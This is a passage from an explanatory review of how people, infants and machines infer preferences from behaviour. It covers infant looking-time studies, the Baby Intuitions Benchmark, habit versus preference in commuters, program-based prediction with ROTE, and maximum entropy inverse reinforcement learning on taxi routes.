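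This answers the narrowest form of the objection, because no experimenter wrote the list of alternatives that the model used. But the stories still supplied much of what the model needed, because the researchers wrote three possible actions for each story and built the story around them. In the basketball story, for example, the versions that specify the effort involved include the distance to the nearest knives, which makes cutting the hot dog an obvious alternative. The researchers also decided in advance that desire, effort and exposure were the features that mattered. All this makes the task much easier for a language model than working from an unedited record of someone's lunch break.

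The list may also differ from the one people have in mind. The language model suggested alternatives after learning what the pair did, and Chen and colleagues didn't compare them with alternatives that people came up with. They argue this was unnecessary because all versions of their model used the same suggestions and scores. That is a reasonable way to compare how well the versions fit, but it doesn't establish that people consider those alternatives.

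The preregistered model gave every suggested alternative equal weight, but there is some evidence that people don't. After looking at the model's errors, the researchers added a rule that, when the pair's action is surprising, gives more weight to alternatives relevant to the question. For a question about how far away the knives are, cutting the burrito would count for more than walking away. The rule improved held-out predictions in three of the five studies where they applied it, made no clear difference in one, and made predictions slightly worse in the other. A more direct test would be to ask participants what else the pair could have done, and see whether those who think of the knife draw different conclusions from those who don't.

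## Infants and neural networks: learning what someone likes from effort and repeated choice

Infants can't rate how much someone likes Korean food, so developmental psychologists measure how long infants look at events. In a typical experiment, an infant watches several similar events and then sees two new ones, one that fits the pattern and one that breaks it. If infants on average look longer at the one that breaks the pattern, the researchers conclude that it surprised the infants.

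In 1998 Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand that kept reaching left for a ball and ignoring a bear on the right. She then swapped the toys. Infants of five and nine months looked longer when the hand reached left again, this time for the bear. They had already seen the hand reach left, so the novelty of the movement can't explain the longer look. Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, take the result to mean that infants expected the hand to reach for the same toy wherever it was.

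If infants look longer at one event than another, they can tell the two apart, and a careful design can narrow down why. The difference in looking time doesn't show how confident they were. Equal looking is harder to interpret, because the infants may have had no expectation or may not have followed the display. *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* reports that looking time and predictive gaze, which is where infants look before an action is complete, can give different results.

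### Jumping a wall

In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues used this method to test whether infants treat effort as evidence of value. In their first experiment, 24 infants watched a cartoon character try to reach one of two others. Each time, a wall fell in its path. To reach one target, the character jumped a low wall but refused a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped the medium wall but refused a high one. Finally, the character stood on level ground between the two targets and went to one of them.

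Suppose the three walls take 1, 2 and 3 units of effort to jump. If the character jumps only when the reward exceeds the effort, the first target must be worth between 1 and 2 units and the second between 2 and 3. Counting visits would not show this difference, because the character reached both targets equally often.

Infants looked longer when the character chose the target it had made less effort to reach. But a higher wall also requires a longer and faster jump, so the infants might have been tracking distance or speed. Liu and colleagues therefore replaced the walls with ramps of different steepness, and then with gaps of different widths, which removed the differences in height.

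| Obstacle | Infants | Average look when the character chose the lower-value target | Average look when it chose the higher-value target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walls | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s |
| Ramps | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s |
| Gaps | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s |

Looking times varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 14 seconds compared with an average difference of about 5. None of the three results is very strong alone, but infants would be unlikely to show the same pattern with walls, ramps and gaps if they were responding to some accidental feature of the animation. *Nature and origins of intuitive psychology in human infants* (Liu, 2020) also describes simpler models that measured effort by path length, measured value by the number of visits, or kept effort and reward separate. Each failed to explain some findings from these and earlier infant studies.

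A follow-up, *Dangerous Ground*, varied the depth of a trench, and so the danger of jumping it. One-year-olds again looked longer when the character chose the target for which it had risked less (24.6 seconds compared with 21.5). This is evidence against the explanation that infants in the earlier work needed only the medium wall, which the character jumped for one target and refused to jump for the other.

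Infants consider more than effort. In *Better Together*, Vizmathy, Begus and colleagues (2024) showed 14-month-olds two agents who had to clear blocks from one of two routes to reach food. When each agent had to move its own block, infants looked longer if the pair took the harder route. When the harder route had one large block that the agents pushed together, infants looked longer if the pair took the easier route and worked separately. A model that counts only food and effort would make the same prediction in both cases, so it needs a term for cooperation or some other explanation of why infants expected it.

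### Five red discs

Children can also learn what someone likes from choices that take no particular effort. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), a squirrel puppet took five toys of one kind, such as red discs, from a box. The box held only red discs, equal numbers of red discs and blue flowers, or mostly blue flowers. Children aged three and four were then shown a red disc, a blue flower and an unfamiliar toy, and had to pick the one the squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys.

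| Share of red discs in the box | Chance of five red discs if Squirrel picks at random | Times children picked the toy Squirrel had taken, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 1.29 |
| 18% | 0.0002 | 1.67 |

Squirrel did the same thing each time, so the children must have taken into account what was left in the box. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* reports that toddlers aged 18 to 24 months do this too. They watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box in which that kind made up either 18% or 82% of the toys. The adult played happily with the five toys in both cases, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when that kind was scarce.

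*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) explains these results with a model that economists use to predict purchases such as cars and refrigerators. It works much like the model in the candy experiments with adults, except that an option's features replace the items in a bag. If the box contains only red discs, Squirrel would take five of them whatever he liked, so under the model his choice reveals nothing about his preferences. Children picked the red disc slightly more often than this predicts, though the difference could be chance. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the children thought Squirrel could have left the box alone. The model fitted better with one unseen alternative added.

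They also use the model to explain a change in children's second year. In an experiment by Repacholi and Gopnik, an adult showed pleasure at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then held out a hand and asked for food. Broccoli made up 12.5% of the 14-month-olds' offers and 69% of the 18-month-olds'. The younger children mostly offered the crackers they liked themselves.

Lucas and colleagues propose that a young child has seen few choices, mostly by relatives with similar tastes. The hypothesis that everyone likes the same things explains those choices well and is simpler than the hypothesis that each person has separate tastes. As the child sees more disagreements, the second hypothesis becomes more probable. A child between the two views should then respond to stronger evidence that someone's tastes differ, and Ma and Xu found this in 16-month-olds. After an adult repeatedly picked a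 boring toy from a set of mostly exciting ones, 44% of children offered the adult a boring toy, compared with 9% when the adult had only boring toys to pick from.

Four-year-olds also distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. In a study by Hu and colleagues, a puppet chose toy A over toy C five times out of five, and toy B over toy C seven times out of ten. The puppet had picked B more often in total, but 86% of children said it would prefer A to B.

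The model explains an impressive range of results with few adjustable numbers, but some of the evidence for it is weak. The squirrel experiment provides only three averages to fit, and for the broccoli experiment the researchers had to invent the food choices a child would have seen at home. Their simulation came closer to the children's offers when they assumed that a child starts 90% confident that everyone shares the same tastes.

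### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi and colleagues built the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, or BIB, to give infants and machines the same test. Its videos show simple shapes moving around a grid, seen from above. Each episode has eight videos that establish how an agent behaves, followed by an expected or an unexpected outcome. In the preference task, the agent repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects, which stay in roughly the same places. The objects then swap places, as in Woodward's experiment. In the unexpected outcome, the agent goes to the same place as before, where the other object now is.

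Other tasks test whether an observer tracks each agent's preferences separately, takes into account when a preferred object is out of reach, expects agents to take short routes, and expects them to fetch a key only when a barrier is in the way.

The researchers tested three main neural networks. Two predicted the agent's next movement, one by processing the earlier frames separately and the other by processing them in order. The third predicted the next frame of the video. The researchers used four-fifths of a set of 28,000 simpler episodes to train all three networks and held back the rest for checking. A network's surprise score for each test video was its largest prediction error in that video. A network got a pair of videos right if this error was larger for the unexpected outcome, so guessing would score 50%.

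The networks predicted short routes well, but none learned the agent's preference. The two that processed frames in order tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object. The third scored only 26.3% on the preference task because it had learned where the agent went, regardless of which object was there.

Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues then showed videos from the benchmark to 11-month-olds over Zoom (*Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines*, 2023). In the main experiment, 58 infants did at least one of six tasks and 32 did all six. Infants looked longer when an agent abandoned its usual object, and when an agent that had taken efficient routes took a needlessly long one. A smaller experiment had found the same two effects. The evidence on preference was fairly weak, since a difference as large as the main experiment's would arise by chance about 1 time in 20 if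 infants had no expectation. On the other four tasks, infants showed no reliable difference in the predicted direction.

Stojnić and colleagues put looking times and prediction errors on a common scale to compare infants with networks. The networks' average mismatch with infants ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, while an imaginary observer that was never surprised had a mismatch of only 0.14. The networks therefore resembled infants poorly, but the infants' responses were weak enough that the unsurprised observer came fairly close to matching them.

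Infants and the networks differ most clearly on preference. Stojnić and colleagues also conclude that infants, unlike the networks, expect efficient movement even from an agent that has previously taken pointless detours. That conclusion is less secure because infants didn't look reliably longer when such an agent took another detour, and it depends on finding no significant difference between their responses to this agent and to an efficient one.

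### A model that starts with preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues (2022), in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind*, instead built the relevant assumptions into the model. Each agent has a probability of choosing each object and its own β, which here measures how directly the agent moves towards its goal. The model is hierarchical because it estimates these lasting traits across videos while also inferring the agent's goal in each one.

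Suppose an agent can go to a blue object or a red one, and the model starts by treating every possible probability of choosing blue as equally likely. If the agent goes to blue on all eight trips, the model gives blue a probability of (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 0.9, on the next trip. For a new agent, the probability is still 0.5. If walls surround the blue object, the model removes it from the options and predicts red.

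Its surprise score combines how far the test video shifts its estimate of the agent's goal, how far it shifts the estimate of β, and how improbable the movement was. The researchers tuned the weights for these measures on a separate set of artificial examples.

| Task | Bayesian model | Movement network, frames separately | Movement network, frames in order | Video network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
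| Preference for an object | 99.7% | 26.3% | 48.3% | 47.6% |
| Separate preferences for separate agents | 99.2% | 48.7% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Preferred object out of reach | 99.7% | 76.9% | 81.6% | 74.0% |
| Efficient movement | 96.0% | 88.8% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| Using a key only when needed | 98.5% | 67.0% | 77.9% | 79.9% |

The comparison favours the Bayesian model because it received the objects' positions and identities directly, along with the rules for walls, keys and locks, while the video network had to work from pixels. However, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that a version of their model that first extracted the objects from 3D scenes did about as well on another edition of the benchmark. The Bayesian model also scores almost perfectly on tasks where 11-month-olds showed no reliable expectation, so it solves the benchmark well but doesn't model infants especially closely.

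### Built-in assumptions or better training

One explanation of the gap is that a machine needs built-in assumptions about agents. The Bayesian model shows that a few such assumptions are enough when the machine is also given the contents of the scene. They may not be necessary, though, because the early networks' training could also explain the gap. In their training videos, agents chose between two objects only when both were very close, and travelled further only when there was a single object. The test required the networks to combine what they had learned from both kinds of video. Gandhi and colleagues designed it this way deliberately, but it means that the training videos never showed an agent passing a nearer object to reach one it preferred.

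Two other results suggest that the choice of data and network matters. Networks that copy movements did better on AGENT, a similar benchmark from 2021, than on BIB. Gandhi and colleagues think this is because AGENT's test scenes are more like its training scenes. Hein and Diepold tested a video transformer, a newer type of network, on BIB in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents' Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*. The transformer matched infants more closely than the earlier networks did, though it still made errors.

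The infant evidence can't settle the question either. The infants needed eight videos while the networks had thousands, but the infants had also spent 11 months watching people. Liu's thesis describes three-month-olds who couldn't yet reach for things themselves but looked longer at an inefficient reach than an efficient one when the reach made an object light up. This suggests that some of the relevant knowledge doesn't depend on practising the action, but three months of watching could still have contributed.

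Vision-language models, which take both images and text, have had far broader training than the BIB networks. *Vision Language Models See What You Want but not What You See* (2024) tested such models on intentions, partly with cartoons from Liu and colleagues' effort experiments and from AGENT. The models were better at judging what people want than what people can see. However, the cartoons are well known, and descriptions of the expected answers may have been in the models' training data.

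Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, found a similar imbalance across 230 models. The models did poorly on abilities that children develop early, such as knowing that hidden objects still exist, and much better on later ones. The paper counts understanding what others want among the later abilities, though the evidence from ten-month-olds suggests that it begins earlier. It also found that larger models often relied on shortcuts, so a correct answer about someone's wishes doesn't show that the model weighed rewards against effort.

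A wrong answer can also be misleading, because the model may have misread the picture. In *BabyVision* (2026), a benchmark of basic visual skills, the best model tested was about 20% behind six-year-olds. One way around this is to combine the two approaches. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model generates guesses about which restaurants an agent might prefer and how it would then move, and inverse planning uses the agent's actual path to choose among them. The system uses a method of inference supplied by the programmer and knowledge about people that the language model gained in training.

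The broadest recent comparison, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on materials from 258 experiments on human common sense. The models' best squared correlation with people's average answers was 0.59 for experiments in text, 0.58 for images and 0.43 for video, while the squared correlation between two halves of the human participants was above 0.9 in all three. The experiments range from physics to moral judgement, so these overall scores don't isolate preference inference. The low score on video is consistent with trouble seeing what happens, but the models also fell well short of the human figure on text, which doesn't require vision.

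## A commuter's old route: telling a habit from a preference

Inverse planning assumes that people compare the outcomes of their options before they act. Suppose a commuter has walked home along a river for months. The council opens a footpath that saves ten minutes, and the next evening she walks by the river as usual. If she weighed the two routes, the river must be worth at least ten minutes of her time. But she may have turned left at the bridge out of habit.

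### Planned actions and habits

Psychologists distinguish between planned and habitual control of action. An agent that plans uses what it knows about the consequences of each action to find one that leads to something it wants now. An agent acting from habit uses a stored value for each action, roughly the average reward that followed it in the past. As Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues explain in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), looking up a stored value takes very little effort, but the value changes only when the agent takes the action again and experiences the result. Planning takes more effort, but it can respond to new information straight away.

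Researchers tell a habit from a preference with a devaluation test. In a study by Adams, rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then took the lever away and paired the food with illness. When the lever came back, rats with moderate training left it alone, while rats with extensive training kept pressing.

*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (2011) represents the poisoning as a change in the food's reward from 1 to −1. A rat that plans expects pressing to lead to −1, so it stops. A rat that has pressed 100 times for food worth 1 has a stored value of 1 for pressing. Falling ill doesn't lower this value because the rat wasn't pressing at the time. Even if it then pressed once and ate the food, a simple average of its rewards would drop only to 0.98.

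The overtrained rat's behaviour is evidence that pressing the lever used to be rewarding, which may no longer be true. An observer who assumed that the rat was planning would wrongly conclude that it likes food that makes it ill. The same animal can also show both kinds of control. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* (2021) reports that after long training, mice kept pressing a lever for a devalued reward, but their licking and their checks for the reward still changed with its value. Licking is therefore better evidence than lever pressing of what such a mouse wants now.

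A habit may not even show that the action was once rewarded. More than a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that rewarded actions become more likely. He also proposed that people tend to repeat their actions regardless of reward, as *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) recounts. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) tested the second idea with a task that gave no external rewards and told people what to choose. The more often people had chosen something in training, the more habitual their later choices were. So the commuter's habit might have started when roadworks left her no other way home for a few weeks.

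The devaluation test has worked less well on people than on rats. In the five experiments of *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), longer training did not make people's behaviour more habitual. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, got the same result from 107 students who trained for one or three days to press keys for money. The researchers then told the students that one of the two outcomes would now lose them money. Most largely stopped pressing for it, but 36 adjusted less, and a researcher could easily have classed them as acting out of habit.

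But these students also rated the money-losing outcome as more pleasant than the others did, and some people had misunderstood the instructions. At least some of them were probably still pursuing something they thought was worth having. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people ate a food until they were full and then could earn more of it. The correlations between how well devaluation worked and how much people changed their behaviour were only 0.20 to 0.32, so this doesn't explain every case. Still, even researchers who control the rewards have trouble telling habit from preference.

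### What observers expect of a commuter

Gershman and colleagues tested whether ordinary observers take habits into account. In Experiment 1a, 264 people saw a map and predicted an agent's route home from work. Some saw the agent take the shortest available route twice, and others eight times. Then a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% expected the agent to take the shortcut, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight.

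This difference is real but small. Gershman and colleagues cite research on virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most people overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available. Navigating a virtual maze isn't the same as commuting, but the comparison suggests that observers expect people to plan more than they do.

The participants then learned that the agent had in fact stayed on the old route, and wrote down why they thought it had. Words such as "habit", "routine" and "autopilot" appeared in 43% of the explanations after two trips and 57% after eight. So people rarely predicted a habit but often used one to explain what happened. These findings are compatible because an unlikely hypothesis can become the leading one if the alternatives make the observed behaviour even less likely.

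Gershman and colleagues point out that repetition may also suggest a preference. Someone who has watched eight trips may be more confident that the agent prefers that route, or may assume that people grow attached to what is familiar. An observer with no concept of habit could therefore have made the same predictions.

They tried to separate these explanations in their next two experiments. In Experiment 1b, they told 51 people that a commuter named Bob might miss the shortcut if he had formed a habit, and asked how likely he was to take it after 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 100 days of commuting. The predicted chance that he would keep to his old route rose from about 0.3 after 5 days to around 0.5, where it levelled off. In Experiment 1c, they asked 33 people nearly the same question without mentioning habits, and the number of days made no reliable difference. They had also told participants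 in 1b that the strength of the habit might change with repetition, which comes close to giving them the answer. The commuting experiments show that people can reason about habits when someone brings them up, but provide little evidence that people do so unprompted.

The remaining experiments used a situation in which a preference would poorly explain the man's behaviour. He starts a new job, and a colleague warns him that his office doorknob jams if he turns it anticlockwise. Nobody wants to jam a door, so an observer who expects him to turn it anticlockwise must think something other than his wishes controls the action. Participants predicted which way he would turn the knob, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise).

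| What participants knew | Knobs at home turn clockwise | Knobs at home turn anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 83 | 41 |
| He turned the knob at once | 85 | 33 |
| He hesitated first | 84 | 64 |

When his knobs at home turned the other way, people on average leaned towards expecting him to jam the door despite the warning. If he hesitated for a moment, they leaned towards expecting him to get it right. In a separate experiment, people thought he was more likely to get it wrong if he was preoccupied with a meeting with his boss, especially if he had the wrong habit from home. People do rely more on habit when they act quickly or are distracted, because planning takes time and attention.

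When participants had to choose an explanation for a jammed door, 32 of 41 chose habit if the man's knobs at home turned anticlockwise, and 9 of 41 did if they turned clockwise. The vignettes are better evidence of unprompted reasoning than the map, at least where people made predictions, though a story that describes the doorknobs in someone's house does hint at what matters. Gershman and colleagues suggest that people may find habit more plausible for a brief action such as turning a knob than for a whole journey.

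### Habit against liking, in numbers

The commuter may walk by the river out of habit, because she likes the route, or because she wants to save time. Suppose an observer gives these explanations prior probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Once the footpath is open, she keeps to the old route with probability 0.9 if she is acting from habit or likes the river route, and with probability 0.05 if she wants to save time.

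When she stays on the old route, Bayes' rule gives posteriors of 0.69 for habit, 0.23 for liking and 0.08 for saving time. The observer can nearly rule out the wish to save time. But habit is still three times as likely as liking, as it was before the walk, because the walk was equally likely under both explanations.

Watching her for longer doesn't help separate habit from liking. After a second evening by the river, their posterior probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25, still 3 to 1. In the café example, a second walk was further evidence of a preference because the only other explanation was indifference. If the observer leaves out habit, as a standard inverse-planning model does, the probability of liking after the first evening is 0.75 instead of 0.23.

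To separate habit from liking, the observer needs a situation in which the two would lead to different behavior. A natural version of the devaluation test might provide one. Suppose builders put up a fence that hides the river, and the commuter knows about it. If she liked the route for its view, she now has much less reason to take it, but a habit would probably persist.

| | Habit | Likes the river | Wants to save time |
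|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Chance of staying on the old route | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Posterior after she stays | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Chance of staying once the hoarding is up | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Posterior if she stays again | 0.92 | 0.08 | below 0.01 |
| Posterior if she switches | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

If she keeps walking by the hoarding, habit is 12 times as likely as liking, but if she switches to the footpath, liking becomes slightly more likely than habit. This test only works if the observer has correctly guessed what she liked about the route. If she liked the quiet and not the view, the hoarding doesn't affect her reason for taking the route, and the observer will mistake her preference for a habit. A researcher might have made a similar mistake about the students who still wanted the devalued outcome.

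Her behaviour when she is late would also help. Someone who enjoys the river has a good reason to skip it when ten minutes matter, whereas people tend to fall back on habit when they are in a hurry. A change of workplace would be another test. If she chose a riverside walk from her new office too, that would be hard to explain as a habit of turning left at one particular bridge. The observer could also ask her, though people don't always know why they do things.

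She may also not know that the footpath exists. This fourth explanation predicts the same walk as habit and liking do, but a strike on the London Underground gave economists a way to look for this kind of ignorance. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied commuters who had to find other routes during the strike. According to a University of Oxford summary, they used 20 days of travel-card records and found that about one in 20 of the affected regular commuters kept their new route afterwards.

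Those commuters' old route had not been evidence of a considered preference. Larcom and colleagues conclude that the commuters learned about better journeys because of the strike, although the disruption could also have broken a habit. The other 19 in 20 are harder to interpret. They may have liked their old route, gone back to it out of habit, or found that it was the fastest.

### Noticing that someone is following a script

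Unlike a habit, which belongs to one person, a script can be followed by many people. When a barista asks whether a customer wants milk, the question reveals very little about what the barista wants. In *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People*, Ullman and Bass (2024) argue that models of how people understand one another have largely neglected such cases. They ran two studies with 4,528 participants in total.

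In the first study, 2,962 people in the United States estimated how many of their interactions over the past week had involved someone who seemed to be acting automatically. The average was about 45%, but this is misleading because the answers clustered around 30% and 70%. At least 35% of the examples people gave came from customer service. Others were more personal, such as a husband who makes listening noises while he looks at his phone.

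In the second study, 1,566 people watched short clips from a set of 90, which included advertisements, news, cooking videos and acting. One group rated how automatic the speaker's behaviour was, while other groups rated how informative, engaging, convincing or likeable the speaker was. When Ullman and Bass repeatedly split the first group in half at random, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.94. People rated automaticity an average of 5.6 seconds after a clip ended, about as quickly as they rated how engaging a speaker was. Automaticity had no reliable relationship with the other qualities except informativeness (a correlation of 0.45).

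People evidently agree about who seems scripted, but neither study checked whether they were right. A good actor can add hesitations to sound spontaneous. Ullman and Bass also note that most of the speakers were performing for a camera, and that people may have decided well before a clip ended, so the response times don't show which judgement comes first.

Ullman and Bass suspect that noticing a script is a separate process that comes before any reasoning about goals. Once an observer decides that the barista is following a script, the observer doesn't need to work out what the barista believes or desires. One objection is that the barista may follow the script out of a desire to do the job well. They accept that their data can't rule this out, but reply that it adds mental states the explanation doesn't seem to need. That seems right for predicting the next question, but the reason for following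 the script may be the only useful evidence of what the barista wants.

The survey also seems to conflict with the map experiments, in which people were reluctant to predict a habit, perhaps because Ullman and Bass defined automatic behaviour for their participants and then asked about it directly. In Experiment 1b, people also took habit into account once the question mentioned it. Neither set of results shows how often people think of automatic behaviour unprompted in daily life.

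### Predicting people with short programs

If much everyday behaviour follows scripts, a machine might be able to predict it without inferring any rewards. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a system for this called ROTE, short for Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables. It gives a language model a record of what an agent did in each situation, and the language model writes 30 short Python programs that might produce the same behaviour. For the commuter, one program might be "walk to the bridge, turn left, follow the river". ROTE then applies Bayes' rule to the programs:

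P(program | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | program) × P(program)

The prior is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. To compute the likelihood, ROTE gives the action that the program picks in each situation a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the other actions, which allows for some noise. If there are six possible actions and ε is 0.1, a correct prediction contributes 0.9 to the likelihood and a wrong one contributes 0.02, a ratio of 45 to 1. After 20 moves, a program that got 18 right is 45³, or about 91,000, times as likely as one that got 15 right, if their priors are equal. ROTE replaces programs that predict almost nothing and uses a weighted vote of the rest to predict the next action.

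Jha and colleagues tested ROTE on scripted agents and human players in a grid with coloured blocks, and on agents run by language models in a simulated house. They compared ROTE with asking a language model directly for the next action, and with AutoToM, in which a language model generates possible beliefs and goals for an agent and inverse planning is used to choose among them. The table gives each method's accuracy with the best of three small language models, and the accuracy of random guessing among the 6 actions in the grid or the 19 in the house.

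| Test | ROTE | AutoToM | Language model alone | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid, next several moves | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| People in the grid, next several moves | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Language-model agents in the house, next action | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.05 |

ROTE did much better than AutoToM in all three tests. But AutoToM was barely better than a random guess on the scripted agents and no better in the other two tests. With two of the three language models, it scored zero in every test, which suggests it often failed to produce a usable answer. These results show that ROTE works better than this version of inverse planning with small language models, but provide little evidence about inverse planning in general.

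The test with human players also supports scripts. Jha and colleagues had ten people play the game with instructions such as to patrol clockwise or move up and down. When 25 other people tried to predict the players' moves, ROTE did about as well overall. It was better on some repetitive routines, while people were better at predicting players with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. We would expect this if some behaviour is better described by scripts and the rest by plans.

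A script can still be more flexible than a copied route because it can contain conditions, such as "turn right at a wall". When Jha and colleagues moved the same scripted agent to a new layout, ROTE's programs were less accurate but still beat the alternatives. Some scripts even contained a goal, such as fetching a green block by the shortest path, so a program can include a small planner.

ROTE doesn't measure how much the agent values anything. A program that correctly predicts the commuter's walk home doesn't show whether she would be glad to hear about the footpath, or how many minutes the river is worth to her. If the bridge closes and the program has no rule for that, it has no reward from which to infer what she would do instead. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that their system predicts only actions. This may be enough for a robot that needs to keep out of her way, and it avoids wrongly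 inferring that she loves rivers. But helping her requires information about what she would prefer.

### Someone who is still finding out

The commuter may not know yet which route she prefers. Most inverse reinforcement learning methods assume that a person's policy is fixed, but someone who tries several routes, or several kinds of film, is learning from each choice. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, work out what an observer can infer from a learner's actions without seeing the reward that follows each one.

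The first case is a no-regret learner. Regret is the total reward the learner would have received by always taking the best action, minus what it actually received. For a no-regret learner, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. An observer can then simply guess that the learner's most recent action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret from following these guesses exceeds the bound on the learner's regret by at most 1, however long the process lasts.

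But the observer can't in general recover how much the learner values each option. Suppose the commuter takes the river route every day. This is the best choice if the river is worth 1 and the footpath 0, but also if both are worth 0.5, so her behaviour can't show which is true. The observer's safest guess is halfway between the two cases, at 0.75 for the river and 0.25 for the footpath, which is wrong by about 0.35 either way (the straight-line distance between the pairs of values). This error recurs every day, so the total grows in proportion to the number of days. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this in general.

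The positive result doesn't cover a commuter who is stuck in a bad habit. If the footpath is better for her and she never tries it, her regret grows by the same amount every day, so she isn't a no-regret learner. An observer who treated her as one would mistake her usual route for the one she prefers.

The other kind of learner follows the Boltzmann choice rule, using reward estimates that become more accurate over time. This learner sometimes takes a worse option, and how often it does so is evidence of how much worse that option is. If the commuter walks by the river on 73 days out of 100 and takes the footpath on 27, and β is 1, the river route is worth about ln(73/27), or 1 unit, more to her than the footpath. As in the café example, the observer has to know β to get this number.

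The choices she made before she knew the routes well distort these counts, but they matter less as the days add up. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if she learns quickly enough and has tried every route at least once, the observer's total error grows roughly with the square root of the number of days. Four times as many days would therefore roughly halve the bound on the average error. The guarantee is weaker when she rarely takes one of the routes. No one has yet shown whether an observer can reproduce the probabilities of all her choices with a similar guarantee.

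Abdel Sadek and colleagues don't regard either learner as a realistic model of a person. The second learner would eventually have to know every reward exactly to follow the Boltzmann rule exactly, and neither model is designed for people who make systematic errors, such as giving in to temptation. They also warn that knowing someone's best action may not be very useful. An observer who has learned only that the commuter prefers the river route can't tell whether she would still take it if a flood made it five minutes longer.

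## Taxi drivers and Google Maps: estimating what drivers value in a route

An observer could list and compare the commuter's two ways home, but a driver crossing a city has far too many possible routes to list. However, GPS devices can record almost every turn a driver takes, which gives researchers much more everyday behaviour to learn from than a laboratory experiment does.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

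Ziebart and colleagues developed maximum entropy IRL to model routes like these. They collected GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They matched the data to a map, divided it into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% of these as too short, noisy or circular.

In their model, a state is a stretch of road and an action is a move onto the next one. The map had over 300,000 stretches of road and 900,000 possible moves between them. The researchers described each route with 22 numbers, called features, including the miles on each type of road, the miles on roads with a given number of lanes, and the number of hard left turns. The reward for a route is a weighted sum of its features. Driving is mostly a burden, so this reward is usually negative. The researchers estimated a single set of weights for all 25 drivers and all destinations.

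Many drivers don't take the fastest route. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) cite research in which only 35% of 2,517 routes were the fastest according to a commercial route planner. They also asked 21 students to choose among seven routes for a familiar trip in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No route was the favourite of more than 8 students in any situation, and the one Google Maps recommended was the favourite of at most 2.

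### How maximum entropy IRL works

Suppose a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. Abbeel and Ng had proposed that a model of this driver should produce the same totals, on average, for the same starting points and destinations:

sum of P(route) × f(route) over all routes = observed average of f

Here f is the list of feature counts for a route. If the driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features, a model that matches the driver's counts earns the same reward as the driver, whatever the true weights are. This guarantee is useful for imitating the driver, but it holds even if the researcher has the wrong weights, so it doesn't show that the researcher has found what the driver values.

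Many sets of route probabilities can match the counts. As Ziebart and colleagues point out, a model could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip but one, and on that trip drive in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and cross 12 bridges. The principle of maximum entropy selects the probabilities with the highest entropy:

entropy = −sum of P(route) × log P(route)

Entropy is higher when the probabilities are more even, so the model makes some routes more probable than others only as much as is needed to match the counts.

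To find these probabilities, we multiply each feature's constraint by an unknown number, called a Lagrange multiplier, and add the results to the entropy. We do the same for the constraint that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(route) to zero then gives:

log P(route) = θ · f(route) + constant

P(route) = exp(θ · f(route)) / sum of exp(θ · f) over all routes

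θ lists the feature multipliers, and θ · f(route) multiplies each feature count by its multiplier and adds the products. The multipliers therefore act as reward weights. The result is the Boltzmann choice rule applied to whole routes, with β included in the weights.

The last step is to find the weights. The ones that make the observed trips most probable are also the ones that make the counts match, so a computer can start with any guess and repeatedly adjust it:

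change in each weight ∝ observed count − expected count

The weight on bridges goes down if the model uses too many of them and up if it uses too few. The measure of fit has only one peak, so the computer can't get stuck at a worse solution.

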